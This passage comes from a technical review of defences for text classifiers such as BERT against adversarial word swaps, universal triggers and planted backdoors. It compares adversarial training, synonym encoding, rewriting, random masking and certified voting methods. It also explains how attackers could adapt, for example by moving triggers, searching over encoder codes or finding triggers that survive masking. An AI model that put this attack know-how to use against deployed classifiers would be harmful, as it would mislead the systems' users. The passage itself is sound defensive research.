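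Surprisingly, leaving out the original texts gave the best clean accuracy. The researchers suggest that the triggers made the training data more diverse. Alternatively, the model may have learned to give less weight to the start of a text, because three irrelevant words always appeared there. This would barely reduce accuracy on unaltered reviews, most of which are much longer than three words, but an attacker could get round this defence by putting the trigger at the end. The experiment tested triggers only at the beginning.

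The clean accuracies also cover only negative reviews, because the paper measures accuracy on the label that the attack tries to flip. A model that predicted "negative" more often after retraining would score better in both columns of the table while misclassifying more positive reviews. Retraining could plausibly have this effect, since many of the paper's triggers are words of praise. The figures therefore can't rule out a loss of accuracy on positive reviews, even in the best setting.

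The 48.8% figure depends heavily on which triggers the final model was tested against. The paper describes a new search in every round, which implies that these triggers were made for the model as it stood at that point, but it does not report a separate search against the finished model. If the triggers came from an earlier round, the true figure could be much lower, as the Yelp result for A2T suggests. Accuracy under attack also varied considerably between rounds, so a careful test would run several searches against the final model and report the most damaging trigger.

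### Whether the search keeps finding new triggers

Critics object that adversarial training removes the triggers the defender knows about, but the next search finds others. Good evidence supports this objection. Wallace and colleagues found effective triggers from every starting point they tried, the second round of training on images brought no improvement, and TextFooler regained its full effectiveness on Yelp. After 100 rounds of retraining on SST, the search still found triggers.

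Defenders of the method reply that it only has to make good triggers harder to find, not remove them all. The SST experiment supports them. Accuracy under attack was between 11% and 23% after 20 rounds, depending on the settings, and reached 33% to 49% in the longer runs. If each round had just replaced one set of triggers with another, accuracy against new ones would not have kept rising. The failed second round on images used only ten patterns, computed before training began, so frequent regeneration may explain the better results on SST.

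More recent work on images also supports the reply. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, noticed that a universal pattern makes a few neurons dominate the network's later layers. They measured this by turning a layer's activations into proportions *p*<sub>k</sub> that add up to 1 and computing the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy *H* of the neurons' activity is 1.39 when four neurons are equally active, and 0.17 when one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each. Democratic Training alters ordinary images to lower this entropy, then trains the network to label both altered and unaltered images correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training data. Because it never computes a universal pattern, the network has no fixed set of patterns to memorise.

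Across seven networks, the success rate of existing patterns that aimed for a chosen label fell from 79% to 3%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. Sun and colleagues then searched for new patterns against six of the repaired networks. As the critics would expect, these worked more often than the old patterns, succeeding 24% of the time on average and 41% on the weakest network, but this was still far below the average of 81% before the repair. Patterns that aimed for any wrong label were harder to stop and still succeeded 30% of the time after training. Sun and colleagues leave language models to future work.

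Making attacks harder may help less for text than for images. The universal patterns that defeated Mummadi and colleagues' best models had to be strong enough for people to see, whereas a text trigger is visible even when the model has no defence. An attacker whose three-word trigger fails can try eight or ten words, and has to do the longer search only once. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* reports retraining results only for three-word triggers. A more useful measure would be the number of words needed to lower accuracy to a given level, before and after retraining.

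## Synonym normalisation

After Yoo and Qi's adversarial training, TextFooler could still change BERT's answer on nine in ten MR reviews by substituting synonyms. Synonym normalisation aims to prevent this by placing an encoder in front of the classifier. The encoder replaces each word with a code it shares with its synonyms, so "delightful" and "pleasing" might both reach the classifier as "pleasant". The system computes *f*(*E*(*x*)), where *x* is the input text, *E* the encoder and *f* the classifier. A swap that leaves *E*(*x*) unchanged can't change the prediction.

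A shared code works against every method of choosing among the words that share it, so the defender doesn't have to predict how an attacker will search for synonyms. The encoder also works with any classifier, needs no attacked texts and adds almost no computation.

### How each word gets its code

In the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), which Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, the encoder is a fixed table from words to codes. It counts as synonyms of a word *w* the *k* nearest words *w′* that satisfy

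$$\|\mathbf{e}_w-\mathbf{e}_{w'}\|_2 < \delta$$

where **e** is a word's embedding. The embeddings are GloVe vectors after counter-fitting, which pulls known synonyms together and pushes opposites apart. Wang and colleagues chose δ = 0.5 and *k* = 10 by experiment. Smaller values left some synonyms with different codes, and larger ones merged words with different meanings.

The algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent, skipping any word that already has a code. For each remaining word, it does the following:

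1. If any of the word's synonyms has a code, the word takes the code of the nearest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
2. The word then passes its code to all its synonyms that don't have one yet.

The classifier is then trained on the encoded texts as usual. Because encoding starts with frequent words, the codes are mostly common words. When Wang and colleagues used a random order instead, accuracy under attack was much lower, though still higher than with adversarial training. For BERT, ordering just the 400 most frequent words was enough to restore good protection.

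### How chains join words that are not synonyms

Suppose "good" is 0.40 from "great", "great" is 0.45 from "superb", "superb" is 0.45 from "lavish", and "lavish" is 0.48 from "wasteful". All other pairs are more than 0.5 apart. (These distances are invented.) If the words are in this order of frequency, the codes come out as follows:

| Word | What happens | Code |
|---|---|---|
| good | Has no coded synonym, so becomes its own code and passes it to "great" | good |
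| great | Already has a code | good |
| superb | Takes the code of "great" and passes it to "lavish" | good |
| lavish | Already has a code | good |
| wasteful | Takes the code of "lavish" | good |

The distance limit applies only to individual links, so a chain of links between words of fairly similar meaning can connect words with very different meanings. The classifier then receives both "a superb film" and "a wasteful film" as "a good film".

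SEM also doesn't guarantee that every swap between near neighbours is harmless, because it can split a chain of synonyms between them. If "lavish" is more frequent than "great" and "superb", the algorithm reaches it before "superb" has a code. "Lavish" then becomes its own code, and "superb" gets the same code. "Great" and "superb" are only 0.45 apart but have different codes, so an attacker can change the classifier's input by swapping them.

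Neighbours in these embeddings are often not synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items. On average, about one of the 30 was a synonym in WordNet, one or two were other forms of the same word, and 27 were neither. WordNet is a strict standard, and SEM's clusters should contain a smaller share of non-synonyms because SEM considers only ten neighbours within a fixed distance. Still, many of the words it merges probably differ in meaning.

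Wang and colleagues reply that classifiers tolerate such errors. When they replaced 10% of the words in AG News items with arbitrary words, a CNN's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. But a news item usually contains many words that reveal its topic, while the verdict of a film review may depend on one or two. SEM lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 0.5 points on AG News and 2.8 points on IMDB film reviews, which fits this pattern.

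A further difficulty is that the attacks also use words that aren't synonyms. Chiang and Lee found that only 20% of the replacements PWWS made in AG News items matched the sense of the original word. One of their examples is "I highly recommend it", where WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend". An encoder that merges only true synonyms would let this swap through. To block it, the encoder would have to treat "recommend" and "urge" as the same word.

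Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) conclude in *BERT is Robust!* that most successful word-substitution attacks shouldn't count as evidence against the classifier. From human ratings of individual swaps, they estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by four methods, including TextFooler and PWWS, fail to preserve meaning. Their test is strict, since a single bad swap disqualifies the whole text. But if their estimate is even roughly right, a defender who merges synonyms to stop these attacks loses useful distinctions between words to solve a smaller problem than the attacks' success rates suggest.

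### Results against synonym swaps

Wang and colleagues tested SEM on IMDB, AG News and Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions and answers on ten topics. For each model and dataset, they sampled 200 correctly classified texts and ran three attacks: PWWS, a greedy search, and a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate texts. They compared SEM with adversarial training, in which they attacked 10% of the training texts with PWWS, added the results to the training data and retrained the model. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

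| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | None | 92.3 | 40.7 |
| IMDB | Adversarial training | 92.5 | 52.2 |
| IMDB | SEM | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| AG News | None | 94.6 | 68.0 |
| AG News | Adversarial training | 94.7 | 78.0 |
| AG News | SEM | 94.1 | 88.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | None | 77.7 | 34.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Adversarial training | 76.5 | 47.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | SEM | 76.2 | 66.8 |

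On IMDB, all three attacks left the encoded BERT at 89.3%, almost its clean accuracy. Weaker models gained even more. An LSTM's accuracy under PWWS rose from 2.2% to 77.3%. A CNN with SEM did about as well under PWWS as one trained with interval bound propagation, which has a mathematical guarantee, and the SEM model's clean accuracy was eight points higher.

The published figures are hard to interpret exactly. If all 200 texts were classified correctly beforehand, accuracy on them should start at 100%. Also, 89.3% of 200 is not a whole number. These inconsistencies are far too small to explain the improvement on IMDB, but differences of a few points mean little.

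A more serious problem is that the attacks took their synonyms from the same counter-fitted embeddings as the encoder. PWWS normally uses WordNet, which would have given it many substitutes outside SEM's clusters. The defender didn't have to foresee the search method, but in effect knew which synonyms the attacker could use. The adversarial training baseline was also weak because it used one batch of stored attacks instead of generating new ones as the model changed.

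Yang, Wang and He (2022), three of the four researchers who developed SEM, tested it against stronger attacks in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*. The attacks could choose from eight synonyms per word, instead of the four allowed in the original experiments, and were run on 1,000 texts per dataset. With SEM, BERT's accuracy under PWWS was 72.3% on IMDB, 64.6% on Yahoo! Answers and 39.9% on Yelp reviews with five star ratings. A form of adversarial training that mixes the embeddings of synonyms reached 50.0% on the Yelp reviews. SEM was more accurate on IMDB, by 72.3% to 65.1%, and much faster to train. An epoch of training on Yahoo! Answers took 371 minutes with SEM, the same as with no defence, and 2,523 minutes with adversarial training.

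Yang and colleagues attribute part of SEM's weakness to words with several meanings. For example, "substantial" belongs to two groups of synonyms, but SEM can give it only one code, which separates it from the other group. Their alternative adds a term to the training loss that pulls each word's embedding towards those of its synonyms and pushes it away from those of randomly chosen words. "Substantial" can then be very close to one group and moderately close to the other. This raised accuracy under the PWWS attack to 81.2% on IMDB and 55.4% on Yelp. Training BERT this way was only slightly slower than with SEM.

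### An added trigger passes through the encoder

There seems to be no published test of a synonym encoder against a universal trigger, so its effect has to be inferred from its design. Wang and colleagues tested only word swaps, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* tests only retraining as a defence. The closest experiment is in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, where Le, Park and Lee (2020) compare their trigger detector with a word recogniser designed to catch misspellings. Their detector did much better, but the word recogniser can detect little in a trigger made of correctly spelt words, and it doesn't merge synonyms.

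SEM encodes each word separately, so for a trigger **t** in front of a text *x*,

$$E(\mathbf{t};x) = E(\mathbf{t});E(x)$$

The encoder replaces words in the trigger with synonyms but doesn't delete any. "Zoning tapping fiennes" might reach the classifier as "planning knocking fiennes", with "fiennes" unchanged because a surname probably has no near synonyms. These substitutions could well stop a trigger from working if it was found on an undefended model and then published.

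Synonym normalisation protects much less against an attacker who knows about the encoder. Every code is a word that the encoder leaves unchanged. The attacker can therefore run the usual gradient search on the encoded classifier, consider only words that serve as codes, and insert the words it finds into any text. The search also takes slightly less computation, because there are fewer codes than words.

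Encoding also does not remove the regularities in the training data that make some triggers work. If "nobody" occurs mostly in SNLI's contradictions, its code will too, unless the other words in the cluster weaken the association. A classifier trained on the codes can then learn the same shortcut.

The best argument that SEM could help against triggers is that successful triggers often contain rare words, and SEM replaces many rare words with common ones. Each code appears more often in training than the separate words would, so the classifier may learn fewer strange responses to it. This might weaken triggers or force attackers to use longer ones. But names and technical terms with no near synonyms keep their own codes, and words such as "nobody" and "tv" are effective without being rare. It would be easy to test this directly by training the same sentiment classifier with and without SEM,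 searching for triggers against each, and comparing accuracy under attack at each trigger length.

Among universal attacks, this defence is best suited to the synonym policy of Maimon and Rokach, which replaces words already in the text. If the policy replaces a word with another that has the same code, the change has no effect. The same is true of the fixed replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues. Protection against both attacks depends on how well SEM's clusters cover the attacker's synonyms. A WordNet swap such as "President" to "Chairman" may well involve words from different clusters.

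### Encodings for misspelt words

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to typing errors in *Robust Encodings* and measure the conflict between merging words and keeping them distinct. Their attacker may make one edit inside every word without changing its first or last letter. "Aet" could then be a misspelling of "at" or "abet". If the two words have different codes, an attacker can use "aet" to turn one code into the other.

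Giving one code to all words linked by shared misspellings prevents this, but it creates the same chains as SEM. "At" and "about" share no misspelling, yet they end up together because each shares one with "abet". Jones and colleagues therefore look for clusters that balance two quantities:

$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B(w_i)| \qquad \text{Fid} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\|\mathbf{v}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c(i)}\|^2$$

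Stability (Stab) is high when a word's misspellings lead to few different codes. ρ(*w*) is the word's frequency, and |*B*(*w*)| is the number of codes its misspellings can receive. Fidelity (Fid) is high when the codes preserve the differences between words. Each word has a vector **v** with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, and **μ** is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in its cluster.

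Merging two words that each have frequency 0.5 lowers fidelity by 0.5, while merging words with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 lowers it by only 0.18, because the shared code is then nearly always right. The method therefore tends to merge a rare word with a common one, and it keeps "at" and "about" separate because both are common. It starts with every word in its own cluster, repeatedly makes the merger that most improves 0.3 × Fid + 0.7 × Stab, and stops when no merger improves it.

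Most sentences have only a few possible encodings, so Jones and colleagues could check every one rather than rely on an attack search. BERT with these encodings had an average accuracy of 71.3% over six tasks against the worst misspellings allowed. Against a limited search, accuracy was 35.3% for BERT with a spelling corrector and 6.6% for BERT alone. The evidence for this defence is much stronger than the evidence for SEM, because no better search within the same rules could lower the 71.3%.

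The drop in clean accuracy is also larger, from an average of 86.2% to 76.1%. Merging all linked words lowered clean accuracy further, to 72.7%, and gave slightly worse accuracy under attack (70.0%), so beyond a certain point more merging loses more correct answers than it saves.

Jones and colleagues say their framework extends easily to synonyms but inserted sentences are harder to handle. Added words can be almost anything, and merging enough words to make every possible addition look the same would also destroy the original text.

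### Replacing words at random

A defender can also replace words with random synonyms instead of mapping synonyms to one fixed code. In *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, Wang and Wang (2020) replace a random selection of words in each training text with random synonyms and make a new selection in every epoch. They do the same to each text the trained classifier receives. The classifier learns during training to give the same label to many versions of a text, and the random replacements made when the classifier is used may undo some of the attacker's changes.

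Wang and Wang's method raised the accuracy of an LSTM on IMDB under PWWS from 26.3% to 82.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.0%. They report that it beats SEM in eight of nine comparisons under PWWS, usually by 5 to 10 points, but neither method is clearly better. Wang and Wang copied SEM's results from an early version of its paper instead of running it themselves. Their undefended LSTM kept 26.3% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 2.2% in SEM's experiments, so their attack was probably weaker. The later version of the SEM paper also reports better results for SEM on AG News, where it is now ahead on one model, behind on another and nearly level on the third.

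Hauser and colleagues train BERT on altered texts, then combine its predictions for eight versions of each input, randomly altered in similar ways. The training alone lowered TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 85% to 52%, and combining predictions lowered it to 4%. Clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. But they tested the second step on attacks that had already beaten the retrained model, not on new ones designed to survive the random changes.

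Random replacement has an advantage over SEM against triggers because the attacker can't know exactly which words will reach the classifier. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) uses it for this purpose against backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with training so that a chosen word later sets the label. The defence replaces 30% of the words, apart from very common ones, with WordNet synonyms. If each word of a three-word trigger has a 30% chance of being replaced, the whole trigger survives about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). However, a name with no synonyms always survives, and an attacker can search for triggers that still work after typical replacements.

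### Training a model to undo the attack

A model that rewrites text can use the whole sentence to decide which words look wrong. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) present ATINTER, a version of the text-generating model T5 that rewrites each text before the classifier receives it. They ran TextFooler on the training texts and trained T5 to recover the original from every altered version, including those from partway through an attack. They also trained it to reproduce unaltered texts exactly.

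The attacks used to test ATINTER could make unlimited queries and choose their own synonyms, which made the test harder than SEM's. The table gives percentages for BERT without and with ATINTER.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success rate | PWWS success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 92.4 → 92.0 | 95.2 → 76.0 | 86.6 → 77.1 |
| MR | 84.2 → 84.3 | 89.3 → 78.9 | 81.3 → 73.6 |
| MNLI | 83.5 → 83.0 | 98.9 → 83.9 | 97.6 → 89.1 |
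| AG News | 94.9 → 94.7 | 81.8 → 27.0 | 56.8 → 36.1 |

ATINTER hardly affects clean accuracy, but most attacks still succeed on datasets other than AG News. A larger rewriter stops more attacks. On SST, the average success rate of five attacks was 71% with the standard rewriter of 220 million parameters and 54% with one of 3 billion. The rewriter can also protect classifiers it wasn't trained with. A rewriter trained with BERT on SST lowered TextFooler's success rate from 95% to 75% against RoBERTa, and from 82% to 69% against a BERT news classifier. ATINTER is slower than methods that change the classifier itself, taking 95 milliseconds per text compared with 22 for one such method.

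Unlike a word-by-word encoder, a rewriter can leave words out, so it could in principle delete a trigger. ATINTER's training does little to teach this, because TextFooler only replaces words and the training otherwise rewards copying the text. Gupta and colleagues didn't test it on triggers. An obvious extension would be to train it to recover the originals from texts with added phrases.

*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) provides some evidence that rewriting can remove added words. It tests translation into French and back against a rare phrase planted as a backdoor. On SST, this lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 42%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 85.8%. On MNLI, the success rate fell to 22.5% and clean accuracy fell by 5 points.

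A planted phrase is easier to defend against than a universal trigger, because the attacker fixes it during training and can't replace it once a defence is added. An attacker searching for a universal trigger can test candidates on the rewriter and classifier together and keep those that still fool the classifier. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried such an attack on ATINTER, but they expect it to be difficult because an attacker normally sees only the classifier's scores, and small changes to a rewriter's input can change its output unpredictably.

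## Ensembles and random masking

A rewriter such as ATINTER gives the classifier a single repaired text, so a trigger only has to survive one repair. In a voting defence, the defender collects many predictions for the same text, from different models or from differently altered copies, and outputs the most common label. This is harder to beat because an attack has to change most of the predictions. If the alterations are random, the attacker also can't know which words each copy will contain.

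The best argument for voting is that a large enough margin guarantees that an attacker cannot alter the result by changing a few words. Suppose 95% of the copies vote for the right label, and changing two words can provably alter at most 20% of the votes. Then no two-word change can alter the result. Adversarial training offers no such guarantee, because a better search may find an attack that the training missed.

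### Models, prompts and altered copies

An ensemble can combine votes from separate models, or from one language model given several prompts (the wording placed around the text to ask for a label). The votes can also come from one model run on many altered copies of the text.

Combining separate models helps only if they are usually right and make different mistakes. With two labels, a majority vote of five independent models is right 84% of the time if each model is right 70% of the time. If an attack lowers each model's accuracy to 40%, the vote is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single model. Models trained on the same data also tend to fail on the same texts.

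Training several models also takes a lot of time and computation. *SHIELD* (2020), which proposes a randomised "multi-expert" defence against several black-box attacks, makes this point about retraining a model such as BERT.

Models with different embeddings might share fewer mistakes, since Li and colleagues found triggers that worked on one kind of embedding and failed completely on another. But an attacker who knows which models are in the ensemble can optimise against all of them at once, as Wallace and colleagues did with two SNLI models. Randomly masked copies of the input require fewer resources than extra models and are harder to optimise against, because there are too many possible copies to include them all in a search.

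### Mixing words with their synonyms

In Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), the copies differ in their embeddings. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, replace each word's embedding with a random mixture of its own and its synonyms' embeddings:

$$\boldsymbol{\nu}(x_i)=\sum_j \beta_j\,\mathbf{x}_j, \qquad \beta_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\beta_j=1$$

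The weights β come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random positive numbers that add up to 1. A copy might represent "delightful" as 70% "delightful", 20% "pleasing" and 10% "charming". The classifier processes 16 such copies, and DNE averages the predicted probabilities, giving more weight to confident predictions.

During training, the mixtures also include synonyms of synonyms, and a gradient search finds the most damaging mixture weights. On IMDB film reviews, an LSTM trained this way kept about 82% accuracy under a genetic attack, compared with 32% after adversarial training and 0.2% with no defence. Its clean accuracy fell by only two points.

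Most of this protection comes from the training rather than the vote. When Zhou and colleagues used one copy instead of 16 with a CNN, accuracy under the genetic attack fell by 9 points. It fell by 35 points when they left out the search for damaging mixtures, and by 45 when they left out the synonyms of synonyms. DNE is therefore better described as a form of adversarial training with a vote that adds a smaller gain. Like synonym encoding, it leaves names such as "fiennes" unchanged.

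### How a vote becomes a guarantee

DNE gives no guarantee of robustness. A classifier has certified robustness on a text if its prediction is correct and provably stays the same under any change within a stated limit. Certified accuracy is the share of texts for which this holds, so it is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the limit. When the proof relies on random copies, it holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, because the defender estimates the vote from a sample.

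*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives such a proof for synonym swaps. It makes many copies of the text, replaces every word in each copy with one drawn at random from a set of related words, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. If the attacker replaces "delightful" with "pleasing", SAFER draws from the set for "pleasing". Where the two sets overlap, the draws can be the same, so the swap can change only part of the vote.

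Suppose each set has 100 words and the sets for any two synonyms share 98 of them. If the attacker swaps five words, all five draws come from the shared parts with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the swaps can move at most 9.6% of the votes. The leading label could lose that much and the runner-up gain it, so a lead of more than 19.2 points is safe. The guarantee therefore covers a vote of 70% to 30% against five swaps, but not against 20, which would require a lead of more than 66 points.

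Ye and colleagues let the attacker swap every word, so even small differences between the sets would add up. They reduce these differences by building the sets from chains of synonyms, like the chains that join words in SEM. If a chain has at most 100 words, all of its words share one set, and swapping one for another changes nothing. They have to cut off longer chains, so the sets for those words differ.

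BERT with SAFER had a certified accuracy of 87.4% on IMDB. Ordinary BERT had 91% clean accuracy but only 20.1% under TextFooler. Larger synonym sets make the vote more stable but obscure the text's meaning. With a CNN, raising the limit on set size from 20 words to 100 increased certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2% and barely affected clean accuracy, but raising it to 1,000 cut clean accuracy to 67.5%. The proof assumes that the attacker uses the defender's list of synonyms, and it doesn't cover added words.

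### Hiding words at random

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduce RanMASK, a defence that needs no synonym list, in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. RanMASK randomly replaces a fixed share of the words in a text with BERT's [MASK] token, classifies many such copies and takes a vote. They train the classifier on masked texts so that it can handle missing words.

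If a copy hides every word the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original text and gets the same vote. Only copies that show at least one changed word can differ. For a text of *h* words with *k* left visible and *d* changed, their share is

$$\Delta = 1-\binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

Let *p* be the share of copies that vote for the correct label before the attack, Δ the share of copies that the attack could change, and β the share of those changeable copies that vote for the correct label before the attack. The attack can remove at most βΔ from the correct label's share, so the result is safe if *p* − βΔ > 0.5. Zeng and colleagues found that β is very close to *p*.

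Suppose a classifier labels copies of a 40-word news item, each with 36 words hidden at random, and gives 95% of them the correct label. If an attacker changes five words, at least one changed word is visible in 42.7% of the copies. The correct label loses at most 0.95 × 42.7, or about 41 points, leaving at least 54%. With six changed words its share could fall to 48%, so the correct majority is guaranteed only for up to five changes.

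Zeng and colleagues report that RanMASK certifies more than half of AG News items against changes to any five words, and more than half of SST reviews against changes to any two. These figures are probably one word too high. RanMASK hides any given word in a copy of the text with a probability equal to the masking rate, so certifying even one changed word requires a rate above 50%. Yet the paper reports one certified word at rates of 20% to 50%. The printed procedure seems to return the first number of words that fails the test instead of the last that passes, which would make the correct figures four for AG News and one for SST.

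SST is harder than AG News because the sentiment often depends on one or two words. With 90% of the words hidden, accuracy was 91.1% on AG News but 49.6% on SST, no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues therefore hid only 30% of the words on SST when they tested real attacks. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 15.8% to 55.1% on AG News but only from 5.4% to 12.9% on SST. Hiding suspicious words more often raised SST accuracy to 23.4%.

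Part of the measured protection comes from counting votes, which can hide the feedback an attack needs. TextFooler's search relies on small falls in the score for the correct label. If nearly all copies receive the same label, one change may not alter the vote count, leaving the search without guidance. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 78.6% when the system counted votes, but 26.1% when it averaged the classifier's scores. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend averaging scores in tests.

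*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) supports the same conclusion. A model trained on randomly masked texts resisted attacks best when it used a single random copy of the input, and became more vulnerable as the number of copies increased. If voting were the source of the robustness, more copies should help, whereas averaging over more copies removes the noise that misleads an attacker's search. An attacker looking for a universal trigger can avoid this noise by using the gradients of the underlying classifier.

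### Deleting words to cover added triggers

RanMASK's proof compares texts of equal length, so it covers replaced words but not added ones. Random deletion covers both. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method for sequences in general, with malware detection as one application, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to text classification with several labels.

If the system deletes each token independently with probability *q* and an attacker adds *r* tokens, the system deletes all the added tokens with probability *qʳ*, leaving a randomly masked copy of the original text. A correct label that had a share *p* of the vote on the original text therefore keeps at least *qʳp*. With *q* = 0.9 and a three-token trigger, *qʳ* is 0.73, so the prediction is safe if *p* was more than 69%. This holds for any three tokens in any positions. With seven added tokens, *qʳ* falls below 0.5 and the guarantee disappears.

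Deleting 90% of a short review leaves little to classify, but a long article can lose more, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. The median number of altered texts its certificates cover is up to 30 orders of magnitude higher than with earlier certificates, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. That increase may mean only about five more edits, because in a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 30,000, allowing one more substitution multiplies the number of possible altered texts by about a million.

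### Guarantees without a vote

Some methods certify a prediction in a single pass. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the range that each number in a word's embedding can take across the word's synonyms. It then computes the range of possible outputs for each layer. If a unit calculates 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 1 and 1.5 and *b* between 0 and 1, its output lies between 1 and 3. The prediction is safe if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

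The ranges are usually too wide, because IBP allows *a* and *b* to take their worst values together even if no synonym has both. The excess width grows with each layer, which makes IBP hard to use with large models such as BERT. Training a model to keep the ranges narrow also lowers clean accuracy. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, an LSTM trained with IBP had 76.8% clean accuracy on IMDB, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary one.

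Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, instead limit how fast each output can change. Their growth bound matrix contains a number *Mᵢⱼ* for each output *i* and input *j*, at least as large as the corresponding slope anywhere in the permitted range. If an attack moves the inputs by amounts δ*ⱼ*, then

$$|F_i(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})-F_i(\mathbf{x})|\le\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$$

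For example, if the slopes are at most 0.5 and 0.2 and a synonym moves the two inputs by 0.4 and 0.5, the output changes by at most 0.3. Training keeps the matrix entries small. Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, a newer design for processing sequences. They report 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, about 16.7% above IBP.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also limits how fast the slopes change, and adds a corresponding term to the bound. This term is never negative and the first bound already holds without it, so the new bound cannot be tighter, although Bouri, Erradi and Saoud describe it that way. Any gain must come from training the model to respond more smoothly. They report 90.7% certified accuracy on Yahoo, about 23.4% above the earlier method. If this is the Yahoo! Answers dataset on which BERT had 77.7% clean accuracy in the SEM experiments, the figure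 probably counts only texts that the model classified correctly.

These methods need no random copies when the classifier is in use, but their guarantees apply only to word substitutions. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" moves every later word to a new position, which the synonym ranges don't cover.

### How much masking a trigger requires

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CR-UTP*, apply random masking to universal triggers. They argue that any trigger word left visible in a copy guarantees the attack's success on that copy. To win the vote, masking must then hide the whole trigger in more than half of the copies. If the masking rate is *p* and the trigger has *r* words, this requires

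$$p^r>0.5$$

Zeng and colleagues assume the opposite about ordinary attacks, that leaving only some of the changed words visible is often not enough to fool the classifier. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to search rankings, makes the same assumption. If hiding any one word breaks the trigger, the masking rate *p* only has to satisfy 1 − (1 − *p*)*ʳ* > 0.5. The table gives the masking rate that each assumption requires.

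| Words in the trigger | Every word must be hidden | Hiding any one word is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

In a 17-word review, a masking rate of 0.79 leaves three or four words visible and a rate of 0.21 leaves thirteen, so whether masking is practical depends largely on which assumption is used.

For short reviews, the evidence favours the stricter assumption. At a masking rate of 70%, a three-word trigger survives whole in only 2.7% of copies, so the attack should almost always fail if losing one word broke the trigger. But with plain masking on SST, the triggers of Wallace and colleagues still succeeded 80% of the time. TrojLLM, which uses reinforcement learning to find universal triggers for prompted models, succeeded 85% of the time. Raising the masking rate from 30% to 80% lowered attack success by only about 6 percentage points,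 while accuracy fell by about 35. Earlier results from Wallace and colleagues also fit the stricter assumption, since the first word of their trigger did more damage than the next nine combined.

The same 70% masking reduced TrojLLM's success on AG News from 94.5% to 22.4%, which is hard to explain if any surviving trigger word is enough. News items are longer and contain many words that reveal the topic, so a surviving trigger word has less influence on the prediction. The SST figures probably also include errors caused by the masking itself, because a classifier that sees only five words of a review will often be wrong even without a trigger. The stricter rule is therefore a reasonable guide for short sentiment texts but too pessimistic for news.

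### Prompts that work on masked text

Lou and colleagues address the loss of accuracy by searching for better prompts. Their main classifier is RoBERTa-large, adapted with 16 labelled examples per class. They use reinforcement learning to train a small version of GPT-2 to add up to five tokens to the ordinary prompt. It is rewarded when the classifier scores the correct label above the others on masked texts, and when the classifier's predictions on masked texts resemble those it makes on the full texts with the ordinary prompt.

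CR-UTP then uses the five best prompts together. For each masked copy, the prompts vote on a label, and a second vote over all the copies decides the output. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, with 70% masking. The DeepWordBug attack changes characters.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Plain masking | CR-UTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, triggers of Wallace and colleagues | 96.9 | 79.9 | 50.6 |
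| SST, TrojLLM | 91.9 | 85.3 | 50.6 |
| SST, TextFooler | 91.9 | 42.9 | 37.4 |
| SST, DeepWordBug | 93.0 | 45.2 | 21.3 |
| AG News, TrojLLM | 94.5 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Yelp, TrojLLM | 87.9 | 58.3 | 20.1 |

CR-UTP clearly improves on plain masking, but universal triggers still succeed on about half of the SST reviews they target. With CR-UTP, clean accuracy on SST is 85.7%, seven points below the undefended classifier. It is less clear how much accuracy the prompts recover, because the paper gives the clean accuracy of plain masking as 80.9% in one place and 70.5% in another.

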